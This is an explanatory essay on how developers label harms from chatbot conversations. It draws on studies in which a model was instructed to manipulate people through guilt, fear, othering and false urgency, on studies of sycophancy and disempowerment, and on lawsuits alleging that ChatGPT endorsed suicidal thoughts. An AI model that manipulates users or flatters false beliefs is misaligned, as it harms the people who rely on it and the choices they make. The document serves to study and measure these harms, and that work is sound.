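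In the policy studies, participants considered questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between a strong supplement with possible side effects and a gentler one. A belief counted as strengthened if a participant who started neutral or leaning the model's way moved at least half the remaining distance to full agreement, for example from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if a participant who started leaning the other way crossed the midpoint.

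Two further measures covered behaviour. One was a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. The other was a commitment of money: participants could donate part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake extra money on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

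A model judge then searched the replies for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- doubt about the person's environment, such as the news or other people
- doubt about the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The table lists these rates alongside the outcomes in the same domain.

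| Public policy | Static cards | Covert goal only | Told to use tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with a cue | n/a | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated money | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Both versions of the model changed more beliefs and won more signatures than the cards did. The differences in donations were small enough to be due to chance. The version that used more than three times as many cues as the other did not do detectably better on any of the four outcomes. A modest effect is still possible, because the gap in flipped beliefs was about three points, with a margin of error of about six.

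The model had its largest effects in finance, where 65% of participants flipped their belief when it was instructed to use tactics and 62% when it had only a covert goal, compared with 35% of those who read cards. In health, the model with only a covert goal strengthened 50% of beliefs, fewer than the 58% strengthened by the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health may have made it a dull conversation partner. The health cards may also have been unusually persuasive because they were written as focus group reviews. A label based on the size of an effect therefore depends on the baseline used, as other measures of harm do.

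Across all three domains, the two versions of the model differed significantly on three of the 12 outcomes. These were strengthened beliefs in finance and both belief measures in health. In each case, the model instructed to use tactics had the larger effect. Tactics may therefore matter more in some domains than in others. Akbulut and colleagues cannot say which cues were responsible, because they checked the model judge only on policy conversations.

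The effects on belief and behaviour also differed. In policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British or American ones to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to make both kinds of commitment. A developer would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model's relative influence in India depending on whether they labelled only beliefs or only behaviour.

### Tactics as a proxy for effect

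Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their environment. Akbulut and colleagues did not correct these correlations for the number of comparisons. The correlations also do not establish causation, since the model may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting.

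A total count of manipulative cues is a poor measure of how much a model influences people. Fear, guilt and othering were the most frequent cues, so a model trained to stop appealing to fear and guilt would have a much lower count, but it might influence people as much as before. The count is more defensible as a measure of process harm, which doesn't depend on whether the tactic works.

A catastrophe label also needs a severity threshold, and the cue label has none. It counts a mild appeal to guilt over a rail project the same as an attempt to make someone distrust their own memory. The results also depend on whether the label applies to single replies or whole conversations. If cues occurred independently in 8.8% of replies, 37% of five-reply conversations and 60% of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one. A rule that failed any conversation with a cue would fail most conversations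 of ten or more replies, even with a model that had no instructions to manipulate.

The judge's errors add to the uncertainty. On clear examples labelled by university experts, it was right 94.8% of the time. On replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which included many borderline cases, it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time. In a small further test, the experts agreed with the judge more than with lay raters. But their agreement with the judge was 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the right label for a borderline reply is largely unsettled.

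When a language model played the participant, the share of replies with manipulative cues rose to 64.5% when the tested model was instructed to use them and 22.3% when it was not. Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rise to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. A developer who tested only with simulated participants would have overestimated how often the model manipulates real people.

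The experiments have other limits. Participants risked at most a small bonus, and they talked to the model in short exchanges about a topic the researchers set. The studies did not cover companionship or romance, where a chatbot may have months to influence someone. The outcome measures count honest persuasion as well as manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call them measures of persuasive efficacy. A flipped belief is harmful only if the new belief is worse for the person, and the researchers did not try to judge whether it was.

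### Severity ratings in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study, analysed 1.5 million conversations that users started with Claude for their own reasons during one week in December 2025. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that they have inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that are not authentically their own, or act against their own values. A model judge rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment as none, mild, moderate or severe. The rates below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

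| Potential for | Example of mild | Example of severe | Rate of severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | The assistant confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user occasionally asks for its opinion on values | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user asks for direction on minor decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

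Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software. An overall rate can therefore rise because more people ask about relationships, even if the model has not changed.

Sharma and colleagues rate the potential for disempowerment because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did next. They compare this to a doctor's position, which creates potential for disempowerment even if the doctor never abuses it, because the doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and shapes how the patient understands an illness. The judge counted disempowerment as actual only if the conversation itself contained evidence of it, such as a user having acted on a false belief or regretting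 sending a message that Claude had written.

The judge found actual reality distortion in 0.048% of the 1.5 million conversations (about 720) and actual action distortion in 0.018% (about 270). It found no actual value judgment distortion. Sharma and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because a user who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. A rating of potential distortion, like a label for expected harm, can be assigned without waiting for users to report back, but it cannot show which users were harmed.

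Ratings of potential are harder to use in training because they partly describe the user. In the table, only the examples of reality distortion describe something the assistant did. If two users received the same careful reply, the judge might still rate one conversation as severe because that user asks the assistant to decide everything. A developer would then have to work out what the assistant should have done differently.

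Anthropic observes that users in these conversations took an active part, asking what to do or whether they were in the wrong, and usually accepting the answer. The most common cause of potential reality distortion was sycophancy, in which the assistant agreed with what the user already believed. Sycophancy is not one of the eight cues in Google DeepMind's test, so a judge looking for those cues could pass a conversation in which Claude confirms a user's fears of persecution dozens of times.

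Sharma and colleagues found that over 95% of their judge's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe", the level that matters most for a catastrophe label. An earlier screening step also produced false negatives by discarding about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings.

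### The user's own verdict

Claude users can give a conversation a thumbs up or thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. A developer who trained on these ratings could therefore reward the behaviour that creates this potential.

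Among conversations with signs of actual disempowerment, ratings fell well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not their own. But ratings stayed above average when users had come to hold false beliefs and appeared to act on them. People choose which conversations to rate, so these results may not hold for all users.

A user's verdict is most useful for harms that the user can recognise. Someone who sends a breakup message written by Claude may regret it as soon as the reply arrives, but someone who wrongly believes that colleagues are spying on them has no reason to regret the conversation that confirmed this belief. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, people lowered their ratings after the researchers told them whether their purchase met their needs. A developer who asks users for a verdict months later may also have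 to tell them facts they are missing.

### One conversation, three labels

Suppose Dana has £10,000 in savings and asks an assistant whether to lend it to her brother, who is opening a café. Her support for lending it starts at 30 on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant gives ten replies.

| Replies | What the assistant does | Cue | Dana's support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Explains the risks of family loans accurately | None | 30 |
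| 4 | Suggests that refusing would let her family down | Guilt | 20 |
| 5–7 | Agrees each time she says that the café is bound to succeed | None | 65 |
| 8 | Tells her not to trust the bank that refused her brother a loan | Doubt about environment | 75 |
| 9–10 | Writes a message offering the money, and wishes her luck | None | 75 |

A rater who looks for the eight cues marks replies 4 and 8. The appeal to guilt lowered Dana's support by ten points and the remark about the bank raised it by ten, so they cancelled out. Her net change of 45 points came entirely from replies 5 to 7, which contain no cues. If the developer trains only against the marked replies, the next version of the assistant may be just as likely to talk her into the loan.

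A rater who labels the change in Dana records a flipped belief and, once she sends the money, a changed action. This label covers the influence of replies 5 to 7, but it applies to the whole conversation. To assign it to particular replies, the developer would have to ask Dana to rate her belief after each one, and the questions might make her reconsider. She might also have lent the money without any advice. In the policy experiments, nearly a third of the people who only read cards also flipped their beliefs.

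Straight after the conversation, Dana gives it a thumbs up. Her verdict a year later depends on what happens to the café.

| What happens | Dana's loss | Dana's later verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The café succeeds and her brother repays her | £0 | Good advice |
| The café fails and she regrets the loan | £10,000 | Bad advice |
| The café fails and she blames the bank | £10,000 | Good advice |

The first two labels are the same in every row because they depend only on the conversation and on what Dana did next. Her verdict differs between the last two rows, although she loses the same amount in both. In the last row, the assistant's remark about the bank gives her someone else to blame, so the manipulation produces a false negative in the label meant to detect it. Her verdict can also produce a false positive. If the assistant had honestly advised against the loan and the café had then succeeded,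 Dana might have resented good advice.

The developer could improve the tactic label by adding sycophancy to the list of cues. Anderson and colleagues define it as unjustified agreement or endorsement, such as affirming a user's view when the evidence for it is weak. A rater using that definition would mark replies 5 to 7 without waiting for the café to fail, but would need to know enough about new cafés to recognise that Dana's confidence was unjustified.

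### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Dana's conversation ends after ten replies. Dependence on a chatbot develops over many conversations, so researchers usually measure it with questionnaires.

OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly with the MIT Media Lab, summarises the best-known trial. Nearly 1,000 adults in the United States used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and whether the conversations were personal (such as reflecting on what they were grateful for), non-personal (such as discussing remote work) or open-ended. Participants reported their loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and any problematic use.

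Personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but, at moderate levels of use, with lower dependence and lower problematic use. Non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. A rater who treated emotional language as a sign of dependence could therefore have flagged the wrong group. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. Voice conversations were associated with better well-being when people used them briefly and worse well-being when they used them for long periods every day.

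In one study, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day had worse outcomes, but the researchers say their design cannot establish the cause. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use a chatbot more. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found effects in both directions. If a developer treated hours of use as a proxy for harm, the label would also apply to people who were lonely before they started using the chatbot.

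All the participants in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial compared ways of using a chatbot and did not test what happens without one. A later experiment led by Stanford researchers did test this. *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* (Dolan, 2026) reports that regular users felt less lonely and met more people in person when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Most had used AI mainly for everyday work tasks, so the effect was not limited to people who treated it as a companion. This is better evidence that ordinary use affects loneliness, but feeling better during a break does not show that someone was dependent.

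OpenAI also studied ordinary use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025) used automated tools to analyse over 3 million conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. Emotional engagement was rare overall. Even among the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode, only a small group had emotional conversations much of the time, and they were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

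OpenAI notes that averages can hide effects on such a small group. Suppose that 1% of users rise by three points on a five-point dependence scale and nobody else changes. The average rises by 0.03 points, which a trial of 1,000 people would almost certainly miss. Counting the users who pass a severity threshold makes more sense for a catastrophe label, but a trial of that size would have only about ten of them, and fewer in each group it compared.

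The trial was short, and participants may not have reported their feelings accurately. The researchers also advise against generalising the results to other groups or other chatbots.

### Attachment, addiction or delegation

Researchers also disagree about what dependence on a chatbot is. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies of robots and chatbots published or posted between 2010 and 2025. The review team, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, concluded that none of the studies establishes true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

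The review defines attachment and problematic use strictly. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them when distressed, relies on them as a secure base for exploring the world, and suffers when separated. Problematic use involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other parts of life, or continuing despite real harm. Someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every evening may not meet either definition. In one of the 12 studies, a survey of students who used the companion app Replika, 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot.

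The review does not rule out attachment or addiction to chatbots. It covers few studies and describes its selection as non-exhaustive, partly because the records of the original search had been lost. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) argues for treating intensive chatbot use within a framework of behavioural addiction. It cites emerging clinical observations that such use may reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms. The article proposes a framework but does not test it.

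Part of the disagreement comes from the questionnaires. According to the scoping review of mental health harms, researchers either adapt scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or the internet, or write their own. Some of the new scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. An accountant who says she would struggle without a chatbot may be attached to it, or may just rely on it for spreadsheets. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of competing definitions, describes a study that defines addiction to generative AI as excessive attachment and difficulty stopping. This definition combines two conditions that Impram and colleagues keep apart.

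The choice of concept changes what counts as harm. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured emotional dependence as an outcome in its own right. Sharma and colleagues treat reliance and attachment as amplifying factors, which may make disempowerment more likely but are not a form of it. They found severe attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. They also argue that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, as when people can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS.

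A developer can label conversations without settling this dispute. Raters can record specific signs, such as failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep, withdrawal from friends, or distress when the service is unavailable. If researchers later agree on a definition of addiction, the developer can apply it to the same records. With only a single label for "dependence", the developer would have to relabel the transcripts, assuming it still had them.

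Some signs of manipulation and dependence appear only over time. Anderson and colleagues argue that single-session tests tend to miss users' regret, hardening beliefs, falling confidence in their own abilities and gradual over-reliance. They also describe reported cases in which the assistant stayed just as enthusiastic after users asked for a sanity check or mentioned lack of sleep or mounting distress. A rater can label that failure from a single conversation by finding where the user discloses distress and checking whether the assistant then slows down or questions the user's story.

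To label gradual reliance, however, a developer has to connect a user's conversations over weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and suggests studying each user's patterns. Sharma and colleagues could not do this because privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts. If Dana had asked about the loan in ten separate conversations, their judge would have rated each one without seeing the others.

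## Labelling when people disagree about the harm

When three of ten raters call a reply harmful and seven do not, the developer still has to decide what to train on. The best way to decide depends on why the raters disagree. Some may have been careless, the definition may be vague, or they may lack facts about what happened or what caused it. More careful rating, a clearer definition and better evidence can reduce these disagreements. Raters may also have different values. The same improvements cannot remove that kind of disagreement, but they can make it easier to recognise.

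### Four reasons why raters disagree

Raters disagree for several reasons, each with its own remedy, and researchers who study disagreement divide up these reasons in similar ways. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes how Sandri and colleagues attributed disagreements about offensive language to sloppy labelling, ambiguity, missing information or subjectivity. Subjectivity was the main cause in their data.

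| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Careless rating | A rater gives every conversation the same label | Train raters, check their work and remove unreliable ones |
| Vague definition | Raters do not know whether changing the subject counts as a safe reply | Rewrite the definition |
| Missing facts | A text contains a slur that some people have reclaimed, and raters do not know who wrote it | Find out, or leave the case out |
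| Different values | Raters agree on what the reply means but not on whether it is bad | Decide whose judgement counts |

The slur example comes from *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026). *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) calls such cases impossible and recommends reprocessing the data or filtering them out. Filtering is risky for catastrophe labels because slow harms are the most likely to have missing facts, so a developer who dropped every unclear case could be left with only sudden accidents.

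Careless raters can be hard to tell from dissenting ones. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, looked for raters who disagreed with others unusually often, repeatedly gave the same answer, or took an unusually short or long time. They inspected each of these raters' answers by hand before removing anyone. Without that check, a developer could remove the only rater who understood why a reply was offensive.

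To find out which cause applies, *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) infers each rater's private rules from their labels. A language model first marks which concepts appear in each conversation, such as "model: changing the subject". An algorithm then searches for a short list of rules, each a combination of concepts, that reproduces the rater's labels. The researchers compare this list with one derived from expert labels.

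They found that some raters had misread the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had been offensive, when they were supposed to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others marked a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of correcting the user, or if it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both kinds of reply safe, but the written policy did not settle the matter.

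The inferred rules are approximate. In tests with five language models as raters, they reproduced between 71% and 83% of the labels in one dataset. Oesterling and colleagues also warn that vagueness and differing values overlap. To rewrite the policy on changing the subject, a developer has to decide whether leaving a false claim unchallenged is a harm. The new wording will make labels more consistent, but it won't resolve raters' disagreement about that decision.

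### Differences between groups in DICES

Most labelled datasets have three to five raters per conversation, too few to show whether groups of people judge differently. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast. On average, the other 104 rated about 60% of conversations safe and 33% unsafe, and were unsure about the rest.

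Each rater answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, on topics such as bias and misinformation. A single "yes" made that rater's overall verdict unsafe. This rule catches many kinds of harm, but it also means that one mistaken "yes" can make a harmless reply count as unsafe. If a rater had an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question, about 15% of harmless replies would get an unsafe verdict.

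In one conversation, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Homan and colleagues report that 61 of the 104 raters called this unsafe, including 70% of Black raters but only 36% of White raters. A majority vote of all 104 would therefore label the conversation unsafe, but a vote of the White raters alone would not. Even a developer who picked three of the 104 at random would get a majority for "unsafe" only 63% of the time.

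Across a larger collection of 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear effect of race for most groups once they held other characteristics constant, but combinations of characteristics mattered more. For example, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters to avoid the "safe" label. A developer who balanced raters by race alone could miss such differences.

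*PluriHarms* (2026) also found patterns in how people disagree. It collected 15,000 harm ratings from 100 people on 150 prompts, chosen to include many on which people disagree. Raters' traits, such as education and experience of toxic content, helped explain who disagreed with whom. Raters also gave higher ratings to prompts that involved imminent risks and tangible harms. A panel may therefore underrate diffuse and delayed harms even when its members agree.

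Giving raters a precise rule does not produce full agreement either. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, ten raters per item saw the text, its risk category and the relevant safety rule. Individual raters matched the dataset's own label for 88.1% of the initial user requests but only 72.6% of the model's responses. Responses seem harder to judge than requests, and catastrophe labels usually apply to responses.

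### Six ways to turn split ratings into a label

Suppose a user mentions that she uses a wheelchair, and an assistant tells her she is brave to leave the house. Of ten raters, the three who use wheelchairs call the reply harmful, and the other seven call it harmless.

| Rule | Resulting label |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Harmless |
| Any single flag | Harmful |
| Expert ruling | Whatever the expert decides |
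| Soft label | 0.3 |
| Separate labels for each group | Harmful to wheelchair users (3 of 3), harmless to others (0 of 7) |
| Jury of 12 | Harmful if at least seven jurors use wheelchairs |

Majority vote works well when raters make careless mistakes. If each rater is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three raters is right 97% of the time. But in the wheelchair example nobody made a mistake, so the vote only shows which group has more raters. Redwood's practice of counting ties as injury would not change the result, because the raters split three to seven.

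Under the single-flag rule, the objection counts, but so does every rater's mistake. If each rater independently flags 5% of harmless replies by mistake, ten raters will together flag about 40% of them. The rule therefore becomes stricter whenever the developer hires more raters. Oesterling and colleagues suggest a more selective version, which adds the distinctive rules of under-represented groups to those of the majority. A conversation then counts as unsafe if it matches a pattern that one group consistently objects to, and a single accidental flag has much less effect.

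An expert ruling is fast and consistent, but it can differ greatly from what other people think. In DICES, the expert label and the crowd's majority vote disagreed on 34% of conversations. The expert called a conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts write the guidelines for raters, so they may have recognised risks that others missed, or applied their employer's policy more strictly.

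A soft label records the proportion of raters who chose each answer, so a developer can train a model to predict that 30% of people would object. But it does not record who objected, so three careless raters out of ten produce the same 0.3 as three wheelchair users out of ten.

Separate labels keep that information, but they are unreliable when groups are small. If wheelchair users as a whole were evenly split, three picked at random would all call the reply harmful one time in eight. People within a group also disagree. For example, 30% of Black raters did not call the lynching reply unsafe. Unless the assistant adapts to each user, the developer must eventually choose one behaviour for everyone.

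### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer make that choice openly. The system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new example. The developer then specifies a jury, for instance 12 people of whom six are women and four are Black. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts their scores and averages them. It repeats this with 100 juries and takes the median result, so that one unusual draw does not determine the label.

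Averaging scores gives strong objections more weight than counting votes does. The researchers tested the system on abusive online comments and treated an average of 1, "slightly toxic", as the threshold. If three of 12 jurors give a score of 4 and the rest give 0, the average is exactly 1 and the comment counts as toxic, even though those three jurors would lose a vote.

The researchers asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries and could analyse the choices of 16. The dataset's raters were 74% White, and the juries had 2.9 times their share of non-White members. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 13.6% of comments. These were mostly divisive comments. Pairs of raters disagreed 46% of the time on comments whose verdict changed and 37% of the time on the others.

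Jury learning also predicted the chosen jurors' individual scores better than the standard classifier did, with an average error of 0.62 points instead of 1.05. But the votes are predictions, and the dataset had too few raters with some of the requested combinations of characteristics to fill the seats. The method would be hard to apply to slow harms, since each juror's original ratings would have to cover conversations lasting weeks.

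A developer can misuse the method too. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists produces a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing the composition of every jury so that affected people can challenge it. In the wheelchair example, a developer who knows how each group votes can get either label by choosing between six and seven seats. Publication would at least reveal that choice, whereas in an ordinary majority vote the developer makes it when recruiting raters, where others can't see it.

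### When to flag a doubtful case

If the disagreement is about a fact, a developer can decide how cautious to be by comparing the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that the reply is harmful, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Leaving the reply unflagged has an expected cost of p × C_FN, because it is a mistake only if the reply is harmful. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. The developer should flag the reply when

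p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Flag when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

If a miss is 20 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 ÷ 21, or 4.8%. A share of votes is not a probability, even in a purely factual dispute, so the wheelchair reply's soft label of 0.3 can't be used as p. That 0.3 is far above the cut-off is therefore not a reason to flag the reply.

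Suppose ten raters independently check whether medical replies give a dangerous dose, and one reply in ten gives one. If each rater notices 80% of dangerous doses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, a dangerous dose should get about eight flags, so a dose with three flags has only a 0.2% chance of being dangerous. If the danger is subtle, and each rater notices only 30% of dangerous doses but wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, a dose with three flags has a 97% chance of being dangerous. To convert votes into a probability, the developer has to know the base rate and how often raters make each kind of error.

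In a dispute about values, this conversion is impossible because there is no hidden fact for the raters to detect. The share of votes depends on who the raters are. Suppose every wheelchair user objects to the reply and nobody else does. The same reply gets a share of 30% in a panel of ten that includes three wheelchair users, 100% in a panel of wheelchair users only, and 2%, which is below the cut-off, in a large panel where they make up 2% of raters. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would only measure each share more precisely.

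The developer can replace part of the dispute with a factual question, such as what share of wheelchair users would feel demeaned by the reply. Asking more raters from that group would improve the estimate. Because the assistant sent this reply to a wheelchair user, that share is also more relevant than the opinion of a general panel. But the developer still has to decide whether feeling demeaned counts as a harm and, if it does, how large C_FN should be.

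### When psychiatrists disagree

Developers often turn to experts to settle disputes about mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree. After a 90-minute joint practice session, three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented users on eight five-point scales. Reliability on the eight scales ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0.40 is poor. Among the types of risk, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

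Reliability was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply explained the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 replies that a colleague gave a 4. In interviews, the stricter psychiatrist said a high mark required an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

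Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists were applying different clinical philosophies, and that an average of 3 would reflect neither view. The interviews support this, but the two psychiatrists would probably have given similar marks if the rubric had required an explicit reminder. They might still have disagreed about whether that was a good rule, and the developer would have chosen a side by writing it. The study also had only three raters, so it cannot show how common each view is among psychiatrists.

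### The clinicians behind ChatGPT's labels

OpenAI used a much larger group of experts to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the model's replies, or giving general advice. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behaviour, had outside experts review its definitions, and used the guides to train and test the model.

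Psychiatrists and psychologists compared more than 1,800 replies from a new version of GPT-5 and older models, including GPT-4o. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new version than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. But they agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

How good that agreement is depends on the share of replies that were undesirable. If it was half, two clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. If it was a fifth, two clinicians guessing in that proportion would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be barely better than chance. OpenAI calls the reliability fair and acknowledges that experts sometimes disagree about the best reply. It did not explain in the announcement how it combined split ratings, so readers cannot tell whether a disputed reply counted as undesirable.

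OpenAI also estimated how many users have such conversations.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Per million weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

Some users appear in more than one row. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as it refined its definitions and methods. The estimates include users who show signs of distress even if ChatGPT replied well. They do not show whether ChatGPT contributed to the distress.

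A request that looks harmless on its own may look very different after an earlier conversation about suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that addressed such missing facts with "safety summaries", short factual notes carried from one conversation to the next for a limited time. Mental health experts helped OpenAI decide when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider, and for how long.

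In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that could cause the model to respond wrongly in later conversations. They cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and leave out emotional attachment even though OpenAI had made it part of its standard safety tests in 2025.

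### Grading a contested cause

Sometimes people agree that a terrible harm happened but disagree about its cause. Drug regulators face this problem when a patient becomes ill after taking a medicine, and they often rate how likely it is that the medicine caused the illness instead of answering yes or no.

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre use the WHO-UMC scale to grade how likely it is that a drug caused an adverse event. An assessor chooses among certain, probable, possible and unlikely, or uses one of two further categories for cases that need more data or that nobody can assess. The assessor mainly considers whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the event, and whether the patient improved after stopping the drug. For the highest grade, the assessor may also consider whether the problem returned when the patient took the drug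 again.

The Naranjo scale, from 1981, replaces this overall judgement with ten questions, each worth a fixed number of points. A link is classed as definite if the total is 9 or more, probable if it is 5 to 8, possible if it is 1 to 4, and doubtful if it is 0 or less. Agreement between raters rose from 38–63% to 83–92% when the scale's developers introduced the questions. This suggests that vague criteria caused much of the earlier disagreement, but it does not show that the agreed answers were correct.

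### The lawsuits over chatbot users' suicides

Families in the United States and elsewhere are suing OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases against the company. According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims, for people aged 16 to 48.

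The litigation has grown since. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers in the coordinated cases, which also name Microsoft as a defendant (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By December 1, there were 33 coordinated lawsuits (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). A judge also refused to pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and himself (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). In October, eight state attorneys general filed suits against OpenAI with a wider range of accusations (Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026)).

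The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability. In its November 2025 answer to one of the earliest suits, brought by the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said his suicidal thoughts predated his use of it. The company has conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* that its systems at times "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations", but not that they caused any death.

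The Naranjo questions show where the two sides' accounts differ. The table applies them to a typical claim, in which a person dies by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot.

| Question | Points available | Points for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Have conclusive earlier reports established this effect? | 0 or +1 | 0, because the effect is in dispute |
| Did the event follow the exposure? | −1 to +2 | +2 |
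| Could other causes alone explain it? | −1 (yes) to +2 (no) | −1 on a defence like OpenAI's, +2 if there were none |
| Did it get worse with a larger dose? | 0 or +1 | 0 or +1, depending on the chat records |
| Did the person react similarly to an earlier exposure? | 0 or +1 | 0 if there was none |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | 0 or +1 | +1 |
| Four questions on stopping, restarting, a placebo and blood levels | −2 to +5 in total | 0, because nobody can answer them |

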